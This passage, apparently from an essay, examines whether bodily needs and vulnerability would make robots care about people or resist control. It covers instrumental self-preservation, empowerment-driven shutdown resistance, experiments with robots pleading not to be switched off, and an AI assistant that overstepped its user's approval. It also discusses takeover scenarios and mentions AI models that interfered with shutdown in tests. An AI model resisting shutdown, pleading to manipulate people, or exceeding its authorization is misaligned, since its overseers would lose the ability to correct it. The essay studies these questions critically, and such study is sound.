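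Tomczyk suggests that a created autonomous system would function just like an organism without being alive. Her examples do not show that anyone could build one, because she says that groups and combined systems meet the conditions thanks to the living people in them. She leaves open whether an entirely artificial system could meet them. Her argument challenges Jaeger's view that having one's own goals requires biological life, but gives no reason to expect such machines soon.

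### Whether looking after itself gives a system purposes

Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, dispute the inference from self-maintenance to purpose, which Jaeger and the enactivists both rely on. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting more wax, but we don't say it burns wax because it wants to go on existing. Villalobos and Ward ask why we should speak differently about living things.

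Enactivists answer that organisms are organised circularly. What an animal senses affects how it moves, and how it moves affects what it senses, so neither comes first. The animal's processes also produce one another. Enactivists conclude from this that the animal has a point of view from which some things are good and others bad.

Villalobos and Ward reply that the conclusion doesn't follow. Maturana described the same circular organisation, but his theory treats living things as natural phenomena without goals, choices or norms. Anyone who wants to add purposes therefore needs another argument. The enactivists' argument is that we know from our own experience what it is to be alive and have purposes, and that other organisms are living beings too. Villalobos and Ward accept that the enactivists' outlook may be justified on other grounds, but the argument from our own experience is much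 weaker for a robot, which is not a living being like us.

This is also awkward for Riegler, who relies on Maturana for the claim that instructions only trigger changes. On Maturana's view, a system that cannot be instructed may have no purposes either. Riegler concludes that future machines will follow their own purposes, but he does not get that claim from Maturana.

Who is right may not matter for human control, though. A robot that maintained itself and resisted whatever disturbed it would pose the same practical problem for its owner whether it had goals or only behaved as if it did. The question matters more for predicting what the robot will do. If it has a goal, its owner should expect it to try a new method when the old one fails, whereas a robot with only a fixed pattern of movement will keep bumping into the same locked door.

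### Self-preservation without bodily needs

A machine without needs may also have reason to protect itself. Suppose a software agent gets a reward of 100 for finishing a task and has a 90% chance of finishing if people leave it running. Avoiding shutdown is then worth up to 90 to the agent, even though it gets no reward for surviving. Researchers call this instrumental self-preservation, because staying on is only a means to the agent's goal. The same reasoning applies to nearly any goal that takes time to achieve, whether or not the system has a body, though uncertainty about what its user wants can outweigh this incentive, as in the Off-Switch Game.

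Guckelsberger and Salge analyse a more general form of self-preservation, based on a quantity called empowerment. It measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses:

E = max I(A; S)

A is the agent's action, S is what it senses afterwards, and I is the information, in bits, that one carries about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent might choose its actions. If every action has one predictable result, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. A robot that could produce eight such results in an open room would have an empowerment of 3 bits. It would have 1 bit in a cupboard where it could produce only two, and 0 bits if it were switched off. Guckelsberger and Salge conclude that a robot built to maintain its empowerment would try to stop people from shutting it down.

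They add that a robot's energy level behaves differently, because somebody can switch the robot off while its battery is full. The robot with a set point of 70% would lose nothing if its owner charged it to 70% and then switched it off, because its charge would stay roughly at the level its reward formula favours. A need for energy can therefore give a robot less reason to resist the off switch than an ordinary unfinished task does. Empowerment, by contrast, can be calculated for anything that acts and senses, including a software agent that runs commands and reads the results.

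A bodily need differs from a task in two ways that matter for control. First, it recurs, since a robot's battery runs down every day, whereas an agent that has booked a flight has no further reason to stay on. Second, it can be satisfied. A robot that needs a 70% charge gains nothing from charging further, while an agent told to make as much money as possible can always make more. A limited need may therefore be safer than an unlimited task, unless the robot also tries to guarantee its future supply, for example by hoarding batteries. Designers could give either kind of goal to a system with or without a body.

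The evidence so far also suggests that bodily needs are not the main source of the problem. The AI models that interfered with attempts to shut them down in tests had no bodies or bodily needs.

Unlike animals, machines of both kinds can usually be switched on again. If the agent with the unfinished task were 95% sure that somebody would restart it in time to finish, it would expect to lose 4.5 instead of 90 from a shutdown, and it would have much less reason to resist. Its users could give it good reason to expect this by reliably restarting it after maintenance. But they could not honestly offer the same assurance to a machine they had found to be dangerous and meant to switch off for good.

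## Whether a vulnerable body would make a machine care about people

Some researchers agree that bodily needs could give a machine its own goals, but think this would make it safer than a machine with nothing to lose. In their view, a machine that can be damaged would understand harm from its own experience and might learn to avoid harming people. If it did, people would have less need to control it.

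### The argument in *A Call for Embodied AI*

Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *Position: A Call for Embodied AI*, give this as one reason to build embodied AI. The three work for the technology company Huawei. Their reasoning has roughly four steps:

1. Language models do not care about anything, including whether their answers are true.
2. That is why they make things up and are hard to align with human values.
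3. An agent learns to care by acting in a world that includes people and learning from what happens.
4. Developers should therefore build agents that give priority to their own continued existence and to "our bindings to them".

The first step comes from the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and the publisher Shawn Coyne, and the main evidence for it is the failures in the second step. But a model trained to produce likely text will sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, which explains its inventions without reference to care.

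For the third step, Paolo and colleagues cite a 1963 experiment on kittens. One kitten could move around and control a carousel, while another rode on it and saw the same things. Only the active kitten developed normal vision. This is good evidence that kittens need to act to learn to see, but the experiment did not test whether acting made the kitten care more about others.

Paolo and colleagues' evidence that such agents would be easier to align comes from social media. The systems that recommend posts learn almost entirely from their users, and their goals are tied to their survival, since companies adapt or replace systems that fail to hold people's attention. Paolo and colleagues think people feel more in control of these systems than of language models because they can steer them by not clicking. But they also say that recommendation systems can feed addictions and pose greater risks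 than language models. These systems harm some of the people they depend on because their survival depends on people's attention, not their welfare.

Recommendation systems have no physical bodies. Paolo and colleagues call a system embodied if it senses, acts on and learns from its surroundings, so even a network router that adapts to its traffic counts. Their argument could therefore be correct without being a reason to build robots.

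They acknowledge that embodied agents would still need oversight, but expect alignment to become more natural, like raising children or training pets, because people would adjust an agent's goals instead of editing its training data. They also want the agents to evolve without human intervention, which would give people fewer chances to adjust those goals.

### Machines with something to lose

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio set out the idea of a vulnerable machine in more detail in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). Damasio holds that feelings are the mental expression of how well the body is doing. He and Man argued that an intelligent machine should have an overarching goal of its own, self-preservation, which it would pursue through homeostasis.

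Man and Damasio wanted to build such machines using soft robotics. Engineers had recently made soft electronic skin that detects where it has been damaged, and materials that repair themselves. A robot with such a skin could register a cut as a change in its own condition. Man and Damasio expected these machines to have something equivalent to feelings and to work better in a range of environments. They also hoped the machines would care about their own actions, which is different from caring about people.

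Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), a group that included both men, made that connection in *Science Robotics*. They distinguished working out what someone feels, or acting sympathetic, from sharing the feeling. They argued that an AI system that could do only the first two would be like a sociopath, and that preventing this requires AI that is both vulnerable and fully empathic. In Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article for the University of Southern California, Damasio says an empathic AI must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

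As Crable describes it, developers would designate some of the machine's internal variables as its health. Bad actions would destabilise these variables and good actions would stabilise them, and the machine would try to keep them in balance. Damasio has received a US patent for his idea, though Crable says such machines may be some way off.

If bad actions harm the machine only because a developer connected them to its health, the developer must already have decided which actions are bad. The machine's "health" is then a reward like any other, as in the robot with the 70% set point. The developer would still face the usual difficulty of writing a reward that covers every case.

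The comparison with sociopaths also counts against the theory. Sociopaths have vulnerable bodies, and Crable notes that they at least fear consequences for themselves, so a lack of vulnerability can't explain their lack of concern for others.

The same gap appears in *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026), which treats a robot vacuum cleaner's return to its charger as a way of handling distress by restoring homeostasis. The vacuum cleaner does this without showing any concern for people. The paper proposes adding an artificial version of the insular cortex, a part of the brain that may judge bodily states as good or bad, to link the robot's internal states to things outside it. Empathy would then develop through experience.

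### Simulations of hungry agents

None of the experiments described here used a physical robot. *Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) tested a neural network that classified images of handwritten digits. The digits could raise or lower the network's learning rate, which affected how well it could learn. When the researchers kept changing which label went with which digit, this network adapted better than ordinary ones, and its advantage was greatest when the changes were fastest. This supports the claim about adaptability, but the experiment included no people, so it could not test whether vulnerability would make a machine care about them.

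Yoshida and Man (2025) tested care directly in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, using a simulation based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, has none. Each is either fed or hungry, and a fed agent has a 10% chance of becoming hungry at each step unless it gets food. At every step, the Possessor either eats or passes food to the Partner. The run ends if either agent stays hungry for ten steps in a row.

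The Possessor learns by reinforcement to reduce its "drive", a number that is low when it is fed and high when it is hungry. Yoshida and Man compared four versions:

- The Possessor senses only its own hunger.
- It can also see whether the Partner is hungry.
- It cannot see the Partner's hunger, but that hunger adds to its own drive.
- It can see the Partner's hunger, which also adds to its drive.

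In the last two versions, the drive is:

D = D(Possessor) + w × D(Partner)

With w set to 0.5, the Partner's hunger counts half as much as the Possessor's own. Hunger raises an agent's own drive by about 2.94. If the Possessor is fed and the Partner is hungry, passing food reduces D by 1.47 and carries a 10% risk of raising it by 2.94, an average increase of 0.29, so passing is clearly better. If both are hungry, eating reduces D by 2.94 and passing by only 1.47, so the Possessor feeds itself first.

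The Possessor learned to share only when the Partner's hunger added to its own drive. When it could see that the Partner was starving but its own drive was unaffected, it behaved much like a Possessor that could not see the Partner at all. When the Partner's hunger added to its drive but it could not see the Partner, it passed food very often as a precaution. A care robot built this last way might keep bringing a resident food they didn't need.

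Yoshida and Man then made the task harder. The Possessor had to fetch food from one end of a row of five positions and carry it to the Partner at the other. It also had to infer the Partner's hunger from an outward display, a simple stand-in for facial expression. Over 20 trials, the pair survived for an average of 356 steps when the Possessor only observed the display, and 2,147 when it used the display to share the Partner's drive. When it did both, they survived for 2,625, though that gain could easily be due to chance. A Partner that started at its set point and got no food would last about 333 steps, so observation alone barely extended survival.

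These results support the distinction between knowing about a need and sharing it, but they do not show that vulnerability produces care. The care came from w, which the researchers chose. The Possessor's own hunger made it less generous because that hunger competed with the Partner's. Yoshida and Man did not test a Possessor that had no needs of its own and was rewarded only for keeping the Partner fed, but according to the formula, it should pass food whenever the Partner was hungry.

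The paper's best evidence that a body is useful is how the Possessor learned to read the Partner's display. It observed which displays went with its own states, then assumed that the Partner's displays meant the same. This worked because both agents used exactly the same rule to turn hunger into expression. A robot with a low battery does not grimace like a person with a broken hip, so observing itself would teach it much less about that person's state.

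WORLD's *AI is not your mom* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, wants AI to have a "maternal instinct" that puts people's needs above its own. Its care for people would then not come from self-preservation. In the simulation, this would mean setting w above 1, so that the Possessor fed the Partner first even when both were hungry. The article objects that an AI system that keeps learning may change how it weighs its values. A vulnerable machine has the same problem, because learning could lower its w.

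### From looking after itself to looking after others

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, try to derive care without anyone choosing a value for w. Their agent is part of the world it acts in, so events can damage its sensors, its motors and the program that makes its decisions. Unless it keeps working against this, it drifts towards a state from which it can never act again. To survive for long, it therefore tries to keep as many options open as it can. They measure this by empowerment, the quantity that Guckelsberger and Salge used.

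Other agents can increase or reduce those options. Two robots can lift a beam that neither could lift alone, and one can repair the other. So an agent that looks far enough ahead will help others stay able to act. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that such an agent has no fixed boundary between itself and the world. It may come to treat reliable partners as extensions of itself, and so look after them as it would its own arm.

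Animals have always been vulnerable and mortal, and many of them kill each other. A male lion that takes over a pride depends on the lionesses, but he often kills their cubs because another male's cubs delay his chance to father his own. Capuchins sometimes share, but they have a long evolutionary history of living in groups. Needs seem to lead to care under some conditions and to violence under others, so a designer cannot count on a machine to care about people just because it has needs.

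Christov-Moore and colleagues recognise that agents may restrict one another when they think one's gain is another's loss, but argue that this usually backfires in the long run because it destroys options that cooperation would have kept open. That is plausible when the agents need each other. Today's robots need people for electricity and spare parts, so a far-sighted robot would have a reason to keep some people well.

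A machine with a vulnerable body would have a reason to help only the people who are useful to it. Suppose that a care-home robot loses 10 units of whatever it values each time it helps someone. If there is a 20% chance that it will need its technician for a repair worth 100, keeping her well is worth 20 on average, so it helps her. A resident with dementia who has fallen will never repair the robot, so helping him is worth nothing to it, and it leaves him on the floor. He would not benefit much if the robot treated reliable partners as part of itself, because he is hard to predict. Yet eldercare is the first job that Christov-Moore and colleagues mention for such machines.

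Shared dependence would also protect people only while it lasted. If robots could one day mine, manufacture and repair for themselves, this reason for caring about people would disappear at the same time as people lost the power to withhold what robots need.

Christov-Moore and colleagues cite a simulation of an agent and its pet as further support. The agent's only aim was to keep its future actions and situations as varied as possible. When the researchers included the pet's position among those situations, the agent gave up some of its own freedom to let the pet move around more. Nobody had told it to help, but including the pet's position made the pet's movements count towards the agent's score, which has much the same effect as w. Freedom of movement is also different from welfare, so an agent with this aim might let the pet out onto a busy road.

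Yoshida and Man's results offer a partial test of shared dependence. In another of their simulations, both agents roamed a field looking for food. At each step, each agent had a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. Each might therefore need the other, but the agents learned to help only when their drives were coupled.

But this was not a fair test of an argument about the long run. The agents earned rewards for getting closer to their set points, not for staying alive, so a well-fed agent lost almost nothing when its partner starved and the run ended. They also valued a reward 1% less for each step it was delayed, so a rescue after an agent's next accident would count, on average, for only about 5% as much as an immediate one. Agents that planned further ahead and valued survival might have behaved better.

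### Why a caring machine might still resist shutdown

Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that a machine that values its own existence has a reason to stop people from switching it off. They define a state as final if the agent cannot get out of it on its own, even if somebody else could restore it. Being switched off therefore counts as a kind of death, and a promise to restart the machine might not remove its reason to resist. An ordinary software agent with an unfinished task would have less reason to resist a pause.

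They also expect the machine to avoid anything it cannot undo, and they regard this caution as a safeguard. It would make a robot slow to demolish a wall or throw away a patient's letters. But permanent shutdown is the least reversible thing that could happen to the robot, so the same caution would make it resist most strongly when people had decided it was too dangerous to keep.

They reply that a powerful machine with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction because it shares our priorities. They offer no experimental evidence for either claim. A robot's priorities also overlap only partly with ours, since it has a stake in power stations and dry weather but none in crops or clean drinking water.

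Crable warns that threatening to shut down an AI system for bad behaviour could just teach it to avoid detection. A machine built to value its survival would have more reason to do this than one that did not mind being shut down. The magazine Impakter raises a related worry about robots that feel pain, since people often want revenge on whoever hurt them. A robot that learned to strike a rough carer first would be more dangerous than one that learned only to keep away.

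### Raising machines among people

Perhaps a machine with needs would care about people only if it also grew up among people who treated it well. In Vervaeke and Coyne's *NEW AI Book*, a video announcing their book *Mentoring the Machines*, Coyne says that people must look after AI systems if they hope for the same in return. He wants people to see AI systems as children and potential persons instead of servants. He and Vervaeke would have ordinary communities raise them, because they do not think governments or markets can solve the problem.

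In *Why AI needs a physical body to reach its potential*, the computer scientist Mark Lee explains why a body might matter to such an upbringing. He argues that an AI system needs a sense of itself, with its own viewpoint and repertoire of actions, to understand someone else's mind. A designer cannot program this sense of self into it, because the viewpoint would be the designer's. The robot has to acquire it as infants do, first by finding out how its body and objects behave, then by watching and copying its carers.

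A vulnerable body would teach a robot to understand people, but a robot could understand people without caring about them, as a swindler does. In Yoshida and Man's simulation, the agent that could see its partner's hunger but was not affected by it let the partner starve. Evolution has given most children a disposition to become attached to the people who look after them, and upbringing builds on that. A zebra raised by kind people still has a zebra's dispositions, and a robot will have only the dispositions that its designers and its training give it.

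If upbringing did work, robots would have an advantage over children, because a company could raise one robot well and copy its software into thousands of others. The company would also copy any faults the upbringing left.

A parent's authority is supposed to end when the child grows up, so bringing up a machine also changes what people can expect from it. Emmett Shear of the AI company Softmax accepts something like this for AI. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, he thinks that if AI systems are beings rather than machines, today's methods of control could amount to slavery. He wants AI that genuinely cares, and expects people and AI systems to keep renegotiating their commitments as families do. People would then rely on the machine's goodwill instead of using it as a tool. That may be reasonable if the goodwill is real, but they would have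 to judge whether it is before giving up the means to correct the machine.

### Bodies as limits

A body might make an AI system safer even if the system cared about nobody. *Embodiment is Not a Hurdle to AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that bodies keep minds local, slow and comprehensible. A person's senses take in one place at a time, and a person who wants to move a cup has to wait for nerves and muscles. A mind spread across a network might act everywhere almost at once and have experiences that nobody could understand. By making AI lighter and less dependent on hardware, developers may be removing these limits, which the post calls an "Efficiency Paradox". The post proposes that developers consider embodiment as a deliberate constraint, but not that every advanced AI system live in a single humanoid.

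The post is a thought experiment and offers no data. It is right that a single machine is easier to fence in or unplug than a program with copies on many servers. But a body limits an AI system only if the system is confined to it. A model on a distant server can steer a robot in one town while sending emails from another, so the robot adds to what the model can do without slowing its other work. To make the system easier to contain, developers would have to run the whole model on the robot and cut its other connections, and many would not want to give up remote updates and a larger model.

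The post uses AI that runs on phones as an example of both the trend away from bodies and AI that is still tied to a local machine. A model small enough to run on a phone can work in one place without a network, but it is also easier to copy to a million other phones. Efficiency can therefore make AI more or less local, depending on how people use it.

A machine with a body can still move quickly by human standards, as humanoid robots do when they correct their balance. It can also be hard to understand if a large neural network controls it.

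### Observations that would favour care over rival goals

Researchers could test whether vulnerability affects how agents help a partner by training two sets of agents to have the same concern for the partner, but giving only one set needs of its own. If the agents with needs helped more, or kept helping in situations that neither set had met in training, that would support Damasio's view. If they helped less when food was short, that would support the worry that needs turn agents into rivals.

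A second test would use agents with long futures to plan for but no built-in concern for others. Christov-Moore and colleagues should expect these agents to help others anyway. The test should examine how the agents treat a partner that can never repay them, and whether they stop helping a useful partner once they can manage alone. Help that ended at that point would be trade, and people could rely on it only while they had something to offer.

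The most direct test of whether vulnerability reduces human control would be to give a vulnerable robot and an ordinary one the same job, and tell each that it would be switched off permanently after a certain time. If the vulnerable robot used the time to hide or hoard batteries and the ordinary one did not, its vulnerability would have made it harder to control, however kindly it had treated people until then. If it finished the job, put itself away safely and let somebody switch it off, the proponents would have evidence they now lack. But the result would still have to hold for robots clever enough to know they were being tested.

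## Why people find it harder to treat a robot as a tool

A robot with no needs or goals of its own can still be hard to control if its owner feels sorry for it. She may delay shutting it down or wiping its memory because it seems frightened, even though the switch works. Part of what makes a robot a tool is that its owner can stop using it whenever she chooses, and her pity makes that harder.

### How movement makes a machine seem alive

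One explanation for this sympathy is the media equation, a theory that Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass proposed in 1996. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) explain that a few cues, such as speech, are enough to make people automatically follow the social rules they use with other people. For thousands of years only humans gave such cues, so the brain never learned to tell real ones from imitations.

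A machine doesn't need a face to have this effect. In 2015 Boston Dynamics released videos of people kicking its robot Spot. Küster et al., in *I saw it on YouTube*, quote viewers who felt sorry for it, one of them because it looked so much like a dog.

*It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025) found similar reactions to an industrial robot arm. Forty students sorted screws beside the arm for about two minutes and were then asked to press its power switch. For 20 of them, the motors all cut out at once, as they normally would, and 17 of these students described the result negatively, mostly as dying. For the other 20, the arm slowly folded itself up before the power went off, and three described it negatively. Most of the rest said it had gone to sleep or returned to its place.

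However, the researchers had animated the arm to nod at the students and lean towards the screws as if it were interested. A welding arm that ignored everyone might seem less alive. Oberlender and Erel also didn't measure whether anyone hesitated before switching the arm off, so their results show how people felt about doing it but not whether those feelings affected what they did.

### Three experiments with an off switch

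In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues timed how long people took to switch off iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable face. Each person first played the code-breaking game Mastermind with it for eight minutes. The robot gave either good or bad advice, and was either considerate or pushy. The researchers had told everyone that switching it off would erase its memory and personality forever. When the order to switch it off came over a walkie-talkie, the robot begged to stay on, and its speech slowed as the person turned the dial.

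All 38 people in the final analysis switched the robot off. They took an average of 34.5 seconds with the clever, considerate robot and 11.8 seconds with the stupid, pushy one. Turning the dial itself took less than two seconds. But each group had only 8 or 11 people, and times in the slowest group varied widely. The times were also measured from when people were told to switch the robot off, so they included time spent listening to it. And because the robot begged everyone, the experiment could not measure the effect of the begging.

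Horstmann and colleagues tested whether people would hesitate to switch off a robot that objected. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a small humanoid called Nao. A voice then told them they could switch it off if they liked. The robot told 43 of them that it was scared and asked them not to, and 13 of those left it on. Only one of the other 42 did. Of the 14 who left it on, eight said they felt sorry for it, six said they did not want to act against its will, and three said they left it on because they understood they had a choice.

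Those who switched the robot off took an average of 10.0 seconds if it had objected, not counting the objection itself, and 4.7 seconds if it had not. People with very negative attitudes towards robots took about as long in either case. People liked the robot more if it had joked and talked about its birthday in their conversation, but they were not significantly more likely to leave it on than people who had met a purely businesslike version.

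It is easy to decline an invitation to switch something off. In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) instead told 106 students beforehand to switch Nao off when they had finished a task with it. As each student was about to do so, Nao said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." Thirty-five students (33%) did not go ahead. That figure includes students who told the experimenter they did not know what to do, then switched the robot off after the experimenter assured them that this would not harm it.

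The students took an average of 19.6 seconds to decide. Őrsi's thesis, *Ember-robot interakciók egyes pszichológiai aspektusai*, reports that even the quickest group took 8 seconds. Surprise probably caused some of the delay, and the experiment had no silent robot for comparison. Students who had directed the robot during the task turned down its request faster than those who had worked with it as an equal, but they were no less likely to grant it.

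### Robots that plead without a script

In all three experiments, a person secretly controlled the robot. A language model can now generate the robot's side of the conversation. Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell (2025), in *AI or Human?*, connected OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to a two-armed robot that answered questions and accepted packages. For half of the 34 participants, a hidden person chose the robot's words instead. After each of four encounters, participants guessed whether an AI or a person was in control. They were right 71 times out of 136, which is close to chance. They answered "AI" about three-quarters of the time, so most of their mistakes were taking the person for an AI.

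Hriscu and colleagues did not ask anyone to switch the robot off. But the people who left Nao on knew it was a robot, so people can sympathize with a machine without mistaking it for a human.

A robot might also learn to plead without anyone intending it. The agent in the earlier example has a 90% chance of earning a reward of 100 if people leave it running. In Horstmann and colleagues' experiment, a robot's objection raised its chance of being left on from about 2% to 30%. A plea that worked as well for this agent would raise its expected reward by 0.28 × 90, or about 25. A robot that learned by trial and error could therefore start pleading because this increased its reward, without being afraid of anything. Its developers could penalise pleas during training, but only if they noticed them.

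### Whether a body makes the difference

None of the switching-off experiments compared a robot with a character on a screen, so they do not show how much of the reluctance came from the robot's body. Studies of other reactions have had mixed results. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, cites one study in which children felt more empathy for a physical robot than for its on-screen counterpart, and another in which people rated a physical robot and their interactions with it more highly. A third study, also of children, found no significant effect on how attractive or involving they found the robot, and they enjoyed the physical version more only when it made gestures. Seo, Geiskkovitch and colleagues suggest in *Poor Thing! Would You Feel Sorry for a Simulated Robot?* that people may empathise more with a physical robot than with a simulated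 one.

A robot's behaviour may affect how people treat it more than its body does. Horstmann and colleagues cite earlier research in which behaviour did more than physical form to make a robot seem alive. In their own experiment, a spoken sentence that a chatbot could also say changed how people treated the robot.

People also grow attached to chatbots. In *The Imitation of Intimacy*, Masterson, Ye and colleagues (2026) surveyed people about intimate relationships with humans and with AI companions, and their findings challenge the assumption that relationships with AI are bound to be unsatisfying. A body probably strengthens people's sympathy for a machine, but banning bodies would leave much of the problem in place.

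### Whether robots are only tools

In 2010 Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds university research, and its counterpart for the arts and humanities brought together a group of experts who drew up five principles of robotics. In summary, they are:

1. Robots are tools with many uses. Nobody should design them solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
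2. Humans are the responsible agents. They should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including the right to privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Designers should not deceive vulnerable users in order to exploit them, and should make it clear that a robot is a machine.
5. Somebody should have legal responsibility for every robot.

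The fourth principle is the most relevant to attachment. The group accepted that a robot pet could comfort people who cannot keep an animal. But it worried that once an owner had grown fond of the pet, the manufacturer might tell her that the pet had needs and charge her to meet them.

This principle may not work, because people can feel sorry for something they know is a machine. The Nao experiments seem to support that objection, but they don't fully test it. The participants knew Nao was a robot, but the experimenters hid that a person was controlling what it said. If Nao had told them, fewer people might have left it on.

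Joanna Bryson, a member of the EPSRC group, had made a more general case in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). By "slaves" she meant servants that people own, and she argued against building machines to which we would owe anything. Because people design robots and decide, directly or indirectly, what goals they have, it is up to a robot's makers whether it has any claim on us. If they encourage us to treat it as a person, we may give it time and affection that other people need, and companies may blame it for harm they have caused. Bryson concluded that designers should make robots that people can own without obligations and have no reason to befriend.

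Bryson's argument depends on makers knowing which designs would give a robot a moral claim on us. If a robot could suffer, its suffering would still matter even if someone owned it. Bryson can reply that nobody should build such a robot, but a company might do so by accident, since researchers disagree about what suffering requires. A practical difficulty is that people can love what they own, as dog owners do.

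Tony Prescott, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, responded to the EPSRC principles in *Robots Are Not Just Tools* (2017). He accepted that most robots of the time were little more than tools, but gave two reasons not to make this a principle. First, future robots may combine the properties of machines with psychological capacities that we had thought only complex animals could have, which would make them neither living things nor mere mechanisms. Second, people will treat robots as more than tools even when it is clear that they are machines, and ethical principles should allow for this.

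The second reason shows how people behave, but not that they are right. Sailors have long called their ships "she", but the ships are still tools. If people tend to see feelings that aren't there, designers have more reason to avoid encouraging this tendency, as Bryson recommends. Prescott's first reason would be decisive if such robots existed, but it depends on a forecast and gives no way to recognise them.

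Bryson seems right that today's robots are tools, but Prescott also seems right that people can see them as more than that. The Nao robot served only the experimenters' goals, yet some people still refused to switch it off.

### How much control people lose

In Horstmann and colleagues' experiment, people who switched the robot off took 5.3 seconds longer when it objected. A robot walking at 1.5 metres a second would cover 8 metres in that time, enough to reach most people in a room. But nobody in the switching-off experiments was in danger or had any reason to hurry. Someone who saw a robot crushing a child's hand would probably not hesitate because it objected to being switched off.

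People also seem to overcome their sympathy when another person tells them to. Horstmann and colleagues describe an experiment modelled on Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, in which participants believed they were giving electric shocks. When the victim was a robot, every participant went up to the maximum voltage, though many were uncomfortable. In the corresponding experiment with a human victim, 40% did. The reluctant students in Őrsi and colleagues' experiment also needed only a little reassurance.

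Attachment is more likely to affect decisions that people can postpone. Oberlender and Erel cite interviews in which owners of companion robots called repairs "hospitalization", and report that some companies offer funerals for robots that cannot be repaired. Suppose a care home learns that its robot sometimes gives residents the wrong drinks, and that the only fix is to wipe its memory. If residents who are fond of the robot beg the manager to leave it alone, she might put up with the mistakes for months. She could still stop the robot in an emergency, but she would have lost some of her ability to correct it.

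### What plainer robots would give up

Designers can start by leaving out displays of fear, which made the clearest difference in the experiments. A plain appearance should also help. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 201 people videos of someone mistreating a spider-like robot, a two-legged one or a humanoid. How human the robot seemed determined whether people gave it moral consideration.

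But a plain manner would not protect people from a robot that still pleaded. People who switched Nao off after it objected took 14.4 seconds on average if it had been businesslike until then, compared with 6.2 seconds if it had been chatty. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the businesslike robot's sudden emotion clashed with what people had come to expect.

The arm that folded itself up when switched off upset fewer students than the one that collapsed, but students also rated it as more alive, at 3.09 against 2.68 on a five-point scale. The gentler shutdown might make them more willing to switch the arm off again because doing so was less unpleasant, or less willing because the arm seemed more alive.

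Owners might also hesitate less to switch off a robot if it lost nothing as a result. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots* quotes Bartneck saying that people hesitate particularly when a robot would lose its memory or personality. Bryson has recommended backing up robots' memories, which would remove that reason for hesitating without making the robots much less useful.

Removing emotional displays has a drawback when a robot's job depends on a relationship. *Can You Help Me?* (Flanagan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 100 children, found that those of all ages trusted a robot more when it asked for help with a problem than when it only told them about the problem. Children also felt closer to an emotional robot when it asked for help. A tutoring robot that asked for help without showing emotion could perhaps keep the trust, but it would probably lose some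 of the closeness. Whether that loss matters depends on whether closeness helps children learn or mainly makes them want to keep the robot.

Hiding the machine may not be better either. Väänänen, van Berkel and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI Agents for Team Collaboration in Co-located Blue-Collar Work (CAI-BLUE)*, want AI agents to be physically present in factories and repair shops, partly because they expect this to reduce workers' fear of AI and give them more say. They acknowledge that workers might instead see such an agent as an authority, and they have not yet tested either expectation.

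Robots should still be able to object to some orders. Briggs and Scheutz discuss robots that judge whether a command is moral, and point out that a person may give a harmful order because she doesn't understand what it would do. A care robot that silently obeyed such an order would be less safe than one that objected. It can object without claiming to be frightened, for example by telling the nurse that a resident is allergic to the drug she has asked for.

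## What an AI system can do without a body

The main objection to singling out bodies is that AI systems would still have access to networks, money and people if robots were banned. A ban would prevent robot falls and collisions, but if an AI system can already affect the physical world through people and their machines, denying it a body may do little to keep it under control.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, answer the claim that AI is harmless because it has no body. They treat a robot body as one channel of influence among several, alongside software, communication networks, organisations and people who act on a model's output. They summarise an AI system's power as:

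effective power = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

Here c is the system's cognitive ability, a its autonomy, r the resources it can use, d the authority people have delegated to it, and k how closely it coordinates with other systems. The last term, η, stands for its surroundings, including any controls on it. Sienicki and Sienicki don't specify how F combines these terms, so nobody can use it to calculate a system's power. But F has no separate term for a body, so a robot arm would presumably count as a resource, as a bank account would.

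### Channels that need no robot

Software access is the best documented way for an AI system to act without a body. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-intelligence agency, discussed a news report about an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo it. Its user had wanted the booking but had not explicitly approved that way of getting it. The harm was small, though the other customer may have missed a class.

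A second way for an AI system to act without a body is through machines that other people own. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligent AI would probably wipe out humanity. One page of its online supplement, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, suggests that a sufficiently smart AI system could take over robots by hacking them or by tricking the people in charge of them. AI companies might also hand over whole fleets. A general-purpose model can operate a robot that people have connected to it, as Gemini 4 Argon did with Spot, and the 2026 incidents described below show that AI agents can break into computers without permission. It is still conjecture that an AI system will do both and seize a fleet of robots.

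Software also directs a good deal of human labour. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI points out that workers in an Amazon warehouse pick and pack items by following a computer's instructions. Anyone who controlled that computer could send goods wherever they liked, and the workers would have no reason to suspect it. This example is also hypothetical, but it requires no advance in robotics.

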